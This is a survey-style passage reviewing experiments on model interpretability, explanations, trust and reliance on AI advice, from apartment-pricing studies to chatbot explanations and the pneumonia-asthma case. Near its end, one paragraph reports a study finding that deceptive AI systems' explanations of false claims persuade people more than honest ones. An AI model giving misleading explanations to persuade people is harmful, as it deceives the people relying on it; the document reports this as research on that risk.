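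Larger surveys also suggest that people do not have to trust AI to use it. Smith and colleagues cite a 2025 global survey by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG as evidence that public trust in AI is declining, but note that generative AI is becoming more embedded in everyday life. Some people may use a tool they distrust because it saves time, their employer expects it, or they can check its answers.

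Smith and colleagues suggest that poor transparency helps explain the decline in trust. Their one-time survey cannot test this because it did not compare people before and after a change in transparency. It does show that opacity does not stop everyone from using generative AI, since all 250 end users used it, although many said that it lacked features they considered important. But the survey left out people who avoid these tools, so it cannot show how many of them do so because of opacity.

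What people say they want is also a poor guide to what would help them, because they may not know enough about a system to ask the right questions. In one study that Laato and colleagues reviewed, some Netflix users greatly overestimated how much information about them was used to make recommendations. Others did not realise that the recommendations also drew on other people's data, so they had no reason to ask about it.

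People can also misuse the explanations they ask for. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* cites research by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often over-trusted and misused explanation tools, even though engineers receive explanations more often than any other group.

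## Experiments on which models people understand

Interviews and surveys record what people want from an explanation, but not whether they understand the one they get. To find out, researchers give people a model and a task. For a loan officer, the usual tests would look like this:

| Test | Question for the officer |
|---|---|
| Predicting the output | What risk will the model give this applicant? |
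| Answering a what-if question | What would the risk be with one missed payment instead of two? |
| Spotting an error | Is the model badly wrong about this applicant? |
| Rating clarity | How well do you understand the model, from 1 to 7? |

An officer can pass one test and fail another. For example, the SHAP shares for the earlier boosted trees add up to the right risk but give the wrong answer to a what-if question about missed payments. Even an officer who could predict every output might overlook an error, because spotting one also takes knowledge of borrowers. Ratings measure only how well people feel they understand the model.

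### Predicting a model and correcting its errors

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 online workers in the United States. The participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment and, in almost every case, the same predicted price. The groups differed in whether the model used two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and in whether they could see its weights. The first three experiments had these group sizes:

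| Group | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights shown | 248 | 150 | 202 |
| Eight inputs, weights shown | 247 | 150 | 200 |
| Two inputs, weights hidden | 247 | 147 | 202 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | 256 | 151 | 198 |
| No model | 252 | 152 | – |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden, labelled "Human Expert" | – | – | 197 |

In the first experiment, participants practised on 10 apartments and learned the actual price of each. For 12 new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and estimated the price themselves.

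People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst of the four groups with a model, so seeing the weights helped only when there were few of them. Real credit models usually have more than eight weights.

Being able to predict the model did not make people use it better. People who saw a model's two weights reported slightly more confidence in its predictions, but their estimates for ordinary apartments were no closer to the model's prices than those of people whose model had eight hidden weights. Staying closer would have helped, because the model was more accurate than they were.

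The researchers used the last apartment to test whether people would correct a large error. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 per bathroom, however many bedrooms there are, so it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. People who could see the weights corrected the price less than people who could not, even though the weights showed what was wrong. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price. But on a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights also made larger errors. The second experiment, which divided all prices by ten to match typical American housing, gave much the same results.

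### When more information makes things worse

In the third experiment, participants estimated all 12 prices before they heard about the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. This time, seeing the weights did not make them worse at correcting errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The weights may have distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, which they were more likely to notice when they judged the apartment first. Or people in the earlier experiments may have stuck too closely to their own guess of what the model would predict, which was still on the screen and would have been higher for those who could see the weights.

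The fourth experiment, with 800 people, removed the guessing step and used only the two-input model. About half the participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again corrected the model less than people who did not, so guesses left on the screen cannot fully explain the effect. With the warning, this difference was no longer significant.

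This fits the idea that the weights distracted people, but the warning also told them which facts to consider, so it might have helped just as much if the problem was instead that a visible sum made the price look justified. The researchers propose that systems flag unusual cases, ask for the user's own estimate first, or hide the weights until the user requests them.

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) found signs of the same problem among people with relevant jobs. The study recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. The education models predicted which pupils would fail, and the housing models predicted which houses would sell for at least $645,000. Each person used one readable model (a linear regression with its formula or a decision tree with its diagram) and one random forest, with or without SHAP values. Everyone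 also saw how important each input was to the model overall.

For each model, participants predicted one output and named the most important input. Bell and colleagues found no significant difference between the readable models and the random forests on either task. In the education domain, people predicted outputs best with the random forest that had no SHAP values. They were worst at naming the most important input when they had a decision tree. Many chose the input in the tree's first question or in one at the end of a branch, even though they had information that pointed to a different input. The first question applies to everyone, but an input that appears in several later questions can matter more overall.

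Many participants also said the models confused them. In the education study, the shares who gave a confusion rating of at least 4 out of 5 were:

| Model | People | Confused |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest without SHAP | 69 | 20% |
| Decision tree | 83 | 27% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 91 | 38% |
| Linear regression | 77 | 53% |

Confused people were worse at predicting outputs, except with the random forest shown without SHAP values. Bell and colleagues attribute this to too much information. But people who find such tasks hard may feel confused and predict badly whatever they see. The differences between models are better evidence, because people were randomly assigned to models.

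The study is too coarse to show that readable models and black boxes are equally easy to understand. Each person predicted only one yes-or-no output per model, so a guesser would be right about half the time. Everyone also saw which inputs mattered in the random forests, so these models were not completely opaque.

Even a complete description of a model may not help people understand it. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood the information in an explanation more accurately when it ranked the inputs or plotted the model's decisions than when it gave counterfactuals or the model's own structure. Seeing the full structure first did not consistently improve their answers to later questions. The paper also warns that people infer things that an explanation neither confirms nor rules out.

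### The textbook order of models

Charts like DARPA's rank linear models as the easiest to explain, followed by decision trees, support vector machines, ensembles such as random forests, and neural networks. A support vector machine separates two groups of cases with the widest possible gap. Herm, Heinrich and colleagues (2022), in *Stop ordering machine learning algorithms by their explainability!*, asked medical students how well each kind of model explained its predictions. One hundred students rated models that detect heart disease from 13 facts about a patient, and 101 rated models that detect tumours in brain scans:

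| Model | Heart: median rating (1–7) | Heart: accuracy | Brain: median rating (1–7) | Brain: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 4 | 63% | 3 | 44% |
| Decision tree | 6 | 74% | 4 | 58% |
| Support vector machine | 3.5 | 82% | 3 | 66% |
| Random forest | 5 | 78% | 4 | 66% |
| Neural network | 2 | 84% | 2 | 89% |

Students rated the tree-based models highest, the two models with weights lower, and the neural network lowest, so the ratings form three groups rather than a smooth curve. An earlier study by Wanner, Herm and colleagues (2021) on four datasets also found that the trade-off was less gradual than it appears in the charts and varied with the situation.

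The random forest's high rating is misleading, because the students rated a picture of a tree and did not see all 100 trees in the forest. The accuracy figures also exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by choosing a simpler model. On the brain scans, linear regression did worse than a program that always answered "no tumour", which would have been right 55% of the time.

In a second survey, 98 students rated explanations added to the brain-scan network. The median rating was 2 with no explanation, 4 when the explanation described how the scan would have to change to give a different result, and 6 when it highlighted the part of the scan that led to the result or showed similar scans. Herm and colleagues measured which explanations people preferred, regardless of whether they were correct, so a rating of 6 does not mean that an explanation was faithful. They also did not measure whether the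 explanations helped students to diagnose patients.

Bell and colleagues also reject a simple trade-off, and show that the difference in accuracy depends on how it is measured. In the housing task, the best black box classified about 89% of houses correctly, and the best readable model about 88%. But tax assessors can inspect only a quarter of the houses. Among the quarter that each model ranked highest, 85% of the black box's choices were correct, compared with 78% for the best readable model. That black box was XGBoost, but participants worked with a random forest, which scored 78%, the same as the decision tree. The study therefore doesn't show that people can understand a black box that is clearly more accurate.

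### Plots that experts misread

Training in machine learning does not ensure that people understand a model. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Six used the plots of a GAM and five used SHAP plots of boosted trees. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six common problems in the task and rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

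In one of these problems, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with the average, 38, as analysts often do with missing values. The model's predictions then jumped at age 38. Only four of the 11 participants became suspicious. Another participant wrote of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. GAM users read the plots more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding. This is evidence for readable models, although the two tools also drew their plots differently. The researchers had rearranged the input names for about half the participants, so that the least important inputs appeared to matter most. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as the others. Across all groups, about two-thirds considered the model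 ready.

The same kind of error occurs in real hospital data. Chang and colleagues trained GAMs to predict deaths in intensive care. One input measured how well a patient's lungs passed oxygen to the blood. Hospitals often skipped this measurement for healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332. The EBM's curve drops sharply at exactly 332, which could alert a careful reader. A GAM made of smooth curves could not show the drop, and it distorted the predicted risk for patients with values between 300 and 600. A doctor would need to see the problem in the curve and be suspicious enough to ask about it.

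### Curves for correlated inputs

A GAM's curves can mislead even a reader who reads them correctly. Suppose a bank charges a $30 fee for every missed payment and records both the number of missed payments and the total fees. Three models could then give every past borrower the same risk:

| Model | Log-odds per missed payment | Log-odds per dollar of fees | Total per missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
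| A | +0.45 | 0 | +0.45 |
| B | 0 | +0.015 | +0.45 |
| C | +0.60 | −0.005 | +0.45 |

Someone reading model C might conclude that fees make default less likely. We can't tell from the data which model is right, because missed payments and fees always rise together. The models' predictions would differ only if this changed, for example if the bank waived the fee for one applicant's missed payment. Model A would still add 0.45, but B would add nothing and C would add 0.60.

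*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) shows that the problem also arises when the curves for some inputs can approximate the curve for another. In one example, the outcome depends directly on inputs 1, 5 and 6, and input 5 is roughly the square of input 3. A GAM that used input 3 in place of input 5 had a typical error of 0.539, compared with 0.528 for the GAM with the right inputs. An analyst could easily choose the wrong model and report that input 3 affects the outcome.

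How much this matters depends on the purpose. All three of the bank's models show exactly how they calculate their results. That may be enough for a bank that only wants to automate decisions predictably, but not for a researcher who wants to know why people default. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing experts several good models so they can see where the explanations differ.

On the COMPAS data about reoffending, Chang and colleagues found that an ordinary EBM showed clear effects of race, while a version that favoured fewer inputs showed almost none and was about as accurate. The second model could still have learned the same differences through other inputs that correlate with race, so an auditor who looked only at its flat curve for race might wrongly conclude that the data contained no racial bias.

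### Inputs that people don't understand

A simple sum is of little use to readers who do not understand its inputs. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) measured this understanding with the Feature Understandability Scale, a questionnaire on which people rate how well they understand an input, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. After discarding incomplete and rushed answers, they had ratings from 54 people for two datasets, one about customers leaving a phone company and one about detecting smokers from medical tests.

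They converted the ratings to a cost from 1 (clearest) to 5. In the medical data, age had the lowest cost, 1.88, and "hearing (left)" had the highest, 3.38. "Hearing (left)" sounds simple, but respondents may not have known the scale doctors use to record it. In the phone data, "partner" was the least clear input. An input with a plain name can therefore still be unclear if people don't know what its values mean.

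The team then picked the ten most predictive inputs in each dataset and kept the five clearest. For comparison, they also trained models on the five most predictive inputs. Choosing clearer inputs reduced accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points, and in one of four comparisons accuracy rose slightly. In the random forest for smoking, waist size, blood sugar and LDL cholesterol replaced triglycerides and two liver measurements.

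The explanations were not always easier to read. The software had split each category into separate yes-or-no columns, so one explanation included the phrase "their techsupport category is not No". The ratings measure how well people think they understand an input, and each input received only about 14 ratings. Rossberg and colleagues have not yet tested whether the new explanations help anyone.

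### A model, a reader and a task

Many researchers treat interpretability as part of a model's design. Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, for example, call for "inherently interpretable" models in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025). *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) instead describes interpretability as a match between what a user expects a system to do and what it does. Under this definition, the same model can be interpretable to one person and not to another.

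The apartment experiments support the second view. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw from the model's weights that it overvalued bathrooms, so they designed the one-bedroom, three-bathroom apartment, expecting the model to misprice it. But seeing the same weights made participants worse at correcting the model's error. The researchers were experts looking for weaknesses, while the participants were beginners trying to price an apartment.

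Most participants in these studies spent minutes with a model they had never seen before, and practice may change the results. A loan officer who used the same EBM every day might learn its curves and notice when they gave a strange result, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to test this.

The form of the model still matters, because it limits what even the best reader can do. No reader, however patient, can follow hundreds of boosted trees the way they can work through a seven-leaf tree. It is reasonable to call a tree or a GAM readable in form, but "interpretable" should refer to a model, a reader and a task together. A bank could then make a testable claim, for example that its loan officers, after an hour of training, can predict the model's risk estimate to within five points and catch most of its large errors. To make the same claim about applicants or auditors, the bank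 would have to test them separately, on the questions they need to answer.

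## Experiments on trust, reliance and decision quality

A loan officer who understands a model may still trust it too much or follow it in the wrong cases. Researchers have tested whether explanations raise trust and whether they lead to better decisions.

### How closely trust follows explainability

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies. They searched three databases for papers published between 2017 and 2024, found 1,305 records, and kept those that reported the statistics they needed. The pooled correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218), so differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

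The studies' results varied widely around the average, and about 78% of that variation reflected real differences rather than chance. Atf and Lewis's estimate of the spread implies that the true correlation could range from about 0 to almost 0.4, depending on the study.

Atf and Lewis checked for publication bias with a funnel plot, which charts each study's result against its precision. If small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, the plot looks lopsided. They judged theirs symmetrical, but they report no formal test, and such plots are easy to misjudge by eye. They also write that 30 of the 90 studies measured trust through interviews or observation, but they don't explain how these methods produced correlations.

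Even a reliable correlation would not show that explanations cause trust. An officer who already trusts a model may be more likely to call its explanations clear. A well-built system may also have both good explanations and accurate predictions, and people may trust it because of the predictions. To separate these possibilities, researchers have to randomly choose who gets an explanation. The pooled figure combines studies that did this with studies that only asked for opinions.

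Users' trust can depend more on who built a tool than on its explanations. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna where residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents appreciated the detailed breakdown, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers, not a company, had built it.

Transparency can also reduce trust. Kizilcec (2016) found that giving people more detail about an algorithm can lower their trust in it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclose their use of AI can lose other people's trust. A bank that tells applicants it uses AI could therefore lose some of their trust before it explains any decisions.

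### Why more trust may not mean better decisions

Suppose an AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. One person accepts 90% of its advice, whether right or wrong. Another also accepts 90% of the right advice but only 50% of the wrong advice. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer, so they score as follows:

| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
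|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of everything | 72 of 80 | 2 of 20 | 74 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 50% of wrong advice | 72 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 82 |

The person with the lower score follows the AI more often, 90 times against 82.

More generally, someone who accepts a share a of the right advice and a share b of the wrong advice scores 80a + 20(1 − b). If the two shares are equal, the score is 20 + 60a, which cannot exceed the AI's own score of 80. To beat the AI, a person has to reject wrong advice at more than four times the rate at which they reject right advice.

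An explanation can therefore raise the score without helping people spot errors. If it makes them accept 90% of all advice, right or wrong, instead of 70%, the score rises from 62 to 74. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that this could account for many earlier successes. In one study they cite, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with an AI that explained itself. The AI alone was right 87% of the time, so people would have done even better by accepting all its advice.

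### Confidence scores against explanations

Researchers testing whether people can tell good advice from bad need a task on which neither the person nor the AI is much better than the other. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 72 online workers to guess whether people in a 1994 American census earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each worker judged 40 people from facts such as age, occupation and education. The workers guessed first and then chose between their own answer and the AI's. They earned five cents for a correct final answer and lost two cents for a wrong one. The workers' own guesses were right 65% of the time, and the AI's were right 75% of the time.

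Half the workers also saw a confidence score, which showed how often the AI was right in similar cases, such as eight times out of ten. These workers switched to the AI's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. Workers without the scores switched about equally often at every level of confidence. The scores had the same effect on workers who did not see the AI's answer and had to decide whether to hand over the case.

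This better-placed trust did not significantly improve accuracy. The workers tended to do poorly on the same cases as the AI, so their own guesses were no better than its predictions when the AI's confidence was low. Most of them already agreed with the AI when its confidence was high.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the confidence scores with charts of SHAP values. People who saw the charts switched to the AI's prediction about equally often whether the AI was likely to be right or not, and their accuracy did not improve. But only nine people took part in this test, too few to rule out a useful effect.

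In a much larger experiment, Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks, which were judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, each group had about 100 people. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported an answer. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

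On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. When the text supporting the AI's preferred answer was also highlighted, accuracy was 88%. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the AI's answer and confidence. Poor automatic explanations cannot be the whole reason, because the experiments also included explanations prepared by a person.

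On the beer reviews and the logic questions, arguments for the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, people who saw the AI's explanation did about five percentage points better when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those cases right, so participants may have noticed the AI's mistakes and become more careful.

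The researchers also added an argument for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed uncertain advice less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI's answer improves accuracy only if the person can then work out the right one.

### Making people think before they see advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation. Instead, people form a general view of how good the AI is and follow it accordingly. The researchers therefore tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are design features meant to make people think:

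- The person makes a decision before seeing the AI's advice, and may then change it.
- The person waits 30 seconds for the advice.
- The person sees the advice only after clicking a button to ask for it.

The experiment had 199 participants. Each saw photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. It explained its suggestions by estimating how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar it would taste. The shares of people who picked the right ingredient to remove were:

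| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with explanation and forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, people working without it did six times as well as people who saw its advice with an ordinary explanation. Cognitive forcing helped, but people still did much worse than those without AI. Each time, the AI had missed an ingredient on the plate, so the photograph contained the evidence people needed to correct the error.

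Everyone who received advice could also see an explanation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the harm came from the explanations rather than the advice. It does show that explanations did not protect people from bad advice.

Forcing barely changed overall accuracy across all the meals, because people also rejected more good advice. The figures imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. If the AI had been wrong on only 10% of meals and people had behaved in the same way, forcing would have lowered overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%. A bank with a very accurate model might therefore do worse if it makes its officers think first, unless the errors they catch are especially costly.

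People who gave the AI higher trust ratings were more likely to follow its wrong advice about which ingredient to remove. The more people liked the system, the worse they did when the AI was wrong. A bank that chose the design its officers preferred could end up with the one they relied on most uncritically.

The benefit of forcing also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy mental effort. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

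### What the pooled experiments show about explanations

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and AI performed separately and together. The researchers expressed the 370 resulting comparisons in standard deviations so that they could combine different measures of performance.

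People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither explanations nor confidence scores from the AI made a significant difference to either result.

Explanations may still help in some settings. The analysis compares experiments that differ not only in whether they used explanations but also in their tasks, participants and AI systems. Helpful explanations in some experiments could also cancel out harmful ones in others. Still, if explanations brought large benefits in most settings, those benefits would probably have shown up in 370 comparisons.

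Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered far more. When people were better, working with the AI improved on their performance alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one of the pooled studies, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In the same study, people classified hotel reviews as real or fake with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to take advice on it. They recommend that researchers spend less time on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work.

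*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later automated analysis by the same team, covers experiments with generative AI, such as chatbots. As of October 2026, it included 420 papers and 1,955 comparisons. People with generative AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. Only 171 comparisons also included results for the AI alone, and in these, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

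This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. The result is statistically strong (p = 0.002), but Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. They tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

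Uncritical acceptance of AI advice would also produce a larger gain over people alone. In the 100-case example, someone who would score 60 without help gains 2 points by accepting 70% of all advice and 14 points by accepting 90%. Stronger evidence would be that explanations help people outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone, but the analysis reports no such advantage. It does report this advantage for dividing the work, for example by giving the person and the AI different parts of the task.

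### Explanations and sources from language models

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested how a chatbot's explanations of its answers affect people. The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were right. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither.

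The acceptance columns in the table below come from the experiment. The last column estimates how many decisions would be correct if Theta were right 80% of the time and people accepted its right and wrong answers at the rates measured in the experiment.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions if Theta is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | 58% |
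| With explanation | 78% | 83% | 66% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | 65% |
| With both | 80% | 77% | 69% |

Explanations made people accept more right and wrong answers, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. But if Theta were right 80% of the time, explanations would lead to about as many correct decisions as sources, because accepting more advice usually helps when the advice is usually right. Sources are more useful where wrong answers are common or do serious harm.

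Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound plausible, which may be why people who saw only an answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The sources in the study were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but chatbots sometimes cite sources that are inaccurate or don't exist, so links may help less in everyday use. Participants clicked on a source in only about a quarter of the cases where one was available.

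Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer with a contradictory explanation than one with no explanation. An explanation can therefore help people catch an error if it contains something they can check for themselves.

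In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. People judged the accuracy of the answers better when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect how sure the model was.

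*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also found that confidence and accuracy did not rise together. Participants learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing its answer and 48.8% after also seeing its explanation, although their confidence had risen. They would have done much better by always accepting its answers. The study was small, with only about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics.

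Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared different kinds of explanation. They gave 125 people with a high-school education eight difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. A language model had answered half of them correctly. One group saw only the answers. The others also saw the model's full written reasoning, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. They then judged whether each answer was correct:

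| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% | 60% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66% | 51% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided arguments increase false trust, but their figures support this only for one-sided arguments, which raised the share of wrong answers people accepted. People who saw the full reasoning accepted about as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the summary accepted slightly fewer.

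The researchers favour giving arguments for and against, which reduced acceptance of wrong answers by seven percentage points. But each group had only 25 people, who each judged four wrong answers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Bansal and colleagues had also tried explaining two possible answers, with about 100 people per group, and did not find a significant improvement over confidence scores.

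In 83% of cases, people rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the full reasoning. But a different language model had written the argument afterwards, so it could not describe how the first model had worked.

### How explanations can mislead

A persuasive explanation is especially dangerous when it is meant to deceive. In an experiment with 1,192 people, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) found that AI-generated explanations of false claims persuaded people more than either honest explanations or false labels without an explanation.

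Explanations can mislead without anyone intending it. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, list seven faults and illustrate them with credit decisions:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Unfaithful | The bank blames unstable employment, which the model does not consider |
| Irrelevant | The bank lists every input, including many that had no effect |
| Unstable | Two runs of approximate SHAP pick out different inputs for the same applicant |
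| Incoherent | An applicant with no technical training receives SHAP values |
| Revealing | A counterfactual gives away the bank's income threshold |
| Unnecessary | The bank lists 100 inputs when $200 more income would have changed the decision |
| Cherry-picked | The bank suggests a higher income but hides that it would have approved a man |

They connect these faults to seven kinds of harm: wrong decisions, distrust of useful systems, loss of privacy, leaked business secrets, manipulation, discrimination and wasted money. In one example, an AI predicts that a defendant is unlikely to reoffend, and the explanation lists unstable employment and a criminal record as the most important inputs. The judge misreads these inputs as reasons to expect another crime and throws out a plea agreement.

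In another example, a credit officer receives 20 SHAP values, can't make sense of them, and ignores a model that would have improved the bank's lending. An explanation can therefore cause too little reliance as well as too much. Martens and colleagues also imagine a card company that explains why it did not flag each ordinary payment. At one cent per explanation and 100 million payments a day, the company would spend $1 million a day on messages that customers don't want.

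These cases are invented, so they show how explanations could cause harm but not how often they do. The cherry-picked example is particularly hard to guard against. A higher income might really have changed the decision, so the bank's statement would pass a faithfulness test. An auditor would discover the problem only by asking what else would have changed the decision.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

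Some researchers reply that explanations have failed because most of them do not help people check the answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person checking an AI's claim that a maze has a way out. Without an explanation, the person must either trust the AI or solve the maze. If the AI highlights a path, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. A blocked path proves that the explanation is wrong, but the maze could still have another way out.

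Fok and Weld sorted 29 tests from earlier papers by whether the explanation let people check the AI's answer. In the five tests where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They also did so in three of the other 24 tests, but in those three they had already done so when people saw only the AI's advice and confidence scores. Fok and Weld sorted the tests after the results were known, so their theory may have influenced how they classified unclear cases.

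Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea directly. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's advice against the benefits. Suppose a right answer is worth $1 and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting its advice unchecked is worth 80 cents on average. A check that catches every error adds 20 cents, so it is worth doing only if the person values the effort at less than that. The check must also take less effort than solving the task without the AI. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to five cents, so a more accurate AI gives people less reason to check.

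Five studies with 731 people in total used mazes and a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, because following a path took much less effort than finding one. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to read. Higher pay for correct answers also made people less likely to accept the AI's wrong ones.

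Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain earlier failures. In a reading test, checking a written argument can take as much effort as reading the passage. When someone estimates the calories in a meal, checking an estimate for every ingredient is no easier than making one. In such cases people gain little by checking, so many accept the advice or ignore the explanation.

On this view, an explanation can be useful without being faithful. A highlighted path through a maze helps even if the AI found the exit in a different way. A perfectly faithful explanation may also be useless for judging a particular answer. Even if every weight in a credit model were public, a loan officer could not confirm that an applicant will default. Faithfulness matters more to an engineer looking for faults in the model or an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused the loan.

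Mazes are unusual because anyone can verify a path by looking at it, but part of a loan decision can also be easy to check. If the explanation names two missed payments, the loan officer can call the other bank and ask whether they were the bank's mistake. That takes a few minutes, while rechecking the whole application could take hours. The participants who judged incomes from census records had no way to look for mistakes in the data, so their results provide little evidence on whether explanations help people find them.

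## Deployed systems and legal duties to explain

Most experiments on explanations use invented systems or small stakes, but hospitals and lenders use models to make decisions about real patients and applicants. Several laws entitle people to reasons for those decisions. In medicine, the main dispute is whether thorough testing can replace an explanation. Lenders must give reasons for their credit decisions, but there is disagreement about how much they have to reveal.

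### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. This means that if each model compared 100 random pairs of a patient who died and one who survived, the network would give the patient who died the higher risk in about nine more pairs. On a second dataset, its AUC was about 0.02 higher. The team still chose logistic regression for real patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

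The project had also trained a set of readable rules, which were less accurate than the network. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but those the team asked thought the pattern was probably real, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the prediction might send asthmatic patients home without the treatment that had kept their risk low.

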